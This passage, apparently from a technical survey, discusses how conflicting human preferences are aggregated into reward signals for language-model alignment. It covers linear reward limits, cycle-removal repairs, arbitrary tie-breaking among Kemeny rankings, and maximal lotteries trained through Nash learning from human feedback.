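A reward model that computes scores from a few features cannot produce every order. If the features place three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the score is proportional to the position, only two of the six orders are possible. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a linear model, trained with the Bradley–Terry method, can score a response below one that every rater considers worse.

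Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, combine cycle removal with a measure of what the features cannot express. They first remove a feedback arc set from the majorities, keeping every unanimous preference. Each remaining majority becomes a constraint that the preferred response must score higher by a fixed amount. To make the constraints satisfiable, an optimisation program adds a separate adjustment to each response's linear score and minimises the total size of the adjustments. If the total is zero, the linear formula already satisfies all the constraints.

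With the adjustments, a Condorcet winner always has the highest score. But a new response has no adjustment, so only the linear part is useful in practice. A second version of the program therefore also penalises each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. On one real preference dataset with separate labels for each rater, this version's linear scores violated 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than linear Bradley–Terry scores.

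### Ties that the software settles

All these repair methods return a single answer, even when several are equally close. If a judge prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the three responses have equal shares of wins and none deserves a higher reward. Topological Consensus Rewards deletes one of the three verdicts, which leaves rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Which response gets the 1 depends on the order in which the program examines the responses, so the repair turns the arrangement of the data into a training signal. Pokharel and colleagues make the same point about people, whose place in a housing queue can depend on how the software happens to resolve a judge's contradictions.

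Nasipuri and colleagues suggest sorting the alternatives by number of defeats as a quick way to find a feedback arc set. On the five ballots, a and b have the same number of defeats, as do c and d. Depending on how the program orders tied alternatives, the method discards one, two or three of the six majorities.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, six ballots can split 3 to 3 on a pair. This would happen on 31 per cent of pairs if the models ranked at random, yet each question gets a single Kemeny ranking.

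The starting ratings determine which of the tied rankings Soft Condorcet Optimization returns. If all ratings start equal and every step uses all five ballots, the ratings of b and d rise together at first, then b's becomes higher, and the result is bdac. Starting near dabc can produce dabc instead. The choice between tied rankings also affects the accuracy figures. If the exact solver returned dabc, the comparison would count bdac as wrong on two of the six pairs, although both are Kemeny rankings.

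When there are only a few responses, a program could check every possible order and average the rewards over all those that tie as closest. Eight responses have only 40,320 orders. For the cycle of three, averaging would give each response a reward of 0, the same as leaving the cycle unrepaired.

### A lottery in place of a ranking

A language model does not have to choose one response, because it can give different ones on different occasions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore propose replacing the ranking with a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities p for the responses such that, for every response y:

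sum over all x of p(x) × (margin of x over y) ≥ 0

A defeat counts as a negative margin. No single response, and no other lottery, is then preferred on average to the maximal lottery.

For the five ballots, the only maximal lottery gives b a 60 per cent chance, a and d 20 per cent each, and c none. Its expected margin against a, for instance, is 0, because b loses to a by 1 with weight 0.6 and d beats a by 3 with weight 0.2. Oddly, response a has the same chance as d, although four of the five voters prefer d to a and no Kemeny ranking puts a first. It has this chance because it beats b, the most likely response.

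The case for the lottery is strongest when the majorities form a cycle. For the ballots abc, bca and cab, it gives each alternative a probability of one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that standard training would instead favour whichever response happened to score slightly higher. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it. Adding copies of a response does not change the chances of the others, and linear programming finds the probabilities quickly, whereas finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

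Developers can train a model towards this lottery with *Nash learning from human feedback*. Two versions of the model compete to produce the response that raters would prefer, and at equilibrium neither can improve its chances by changing its responses. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if raters are not evenly split on any pair of responses, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Under their assumptions, with three raters and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, so the equilibrium is usually a mixture of responses when n is large.

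They describe the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does that only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 raters prefer x to y and 49 prefer y to x, the lottery always selects x, just as the Kemeny rule puts x first. A lottery also doesn't help when a question has one right answer and the cycle comes from raters' mistakes, since the model would give wrong answers part of the time. And it doesn't rank the responses it leaves out, so a leaderboard or a queue of patients still needs a ranking.
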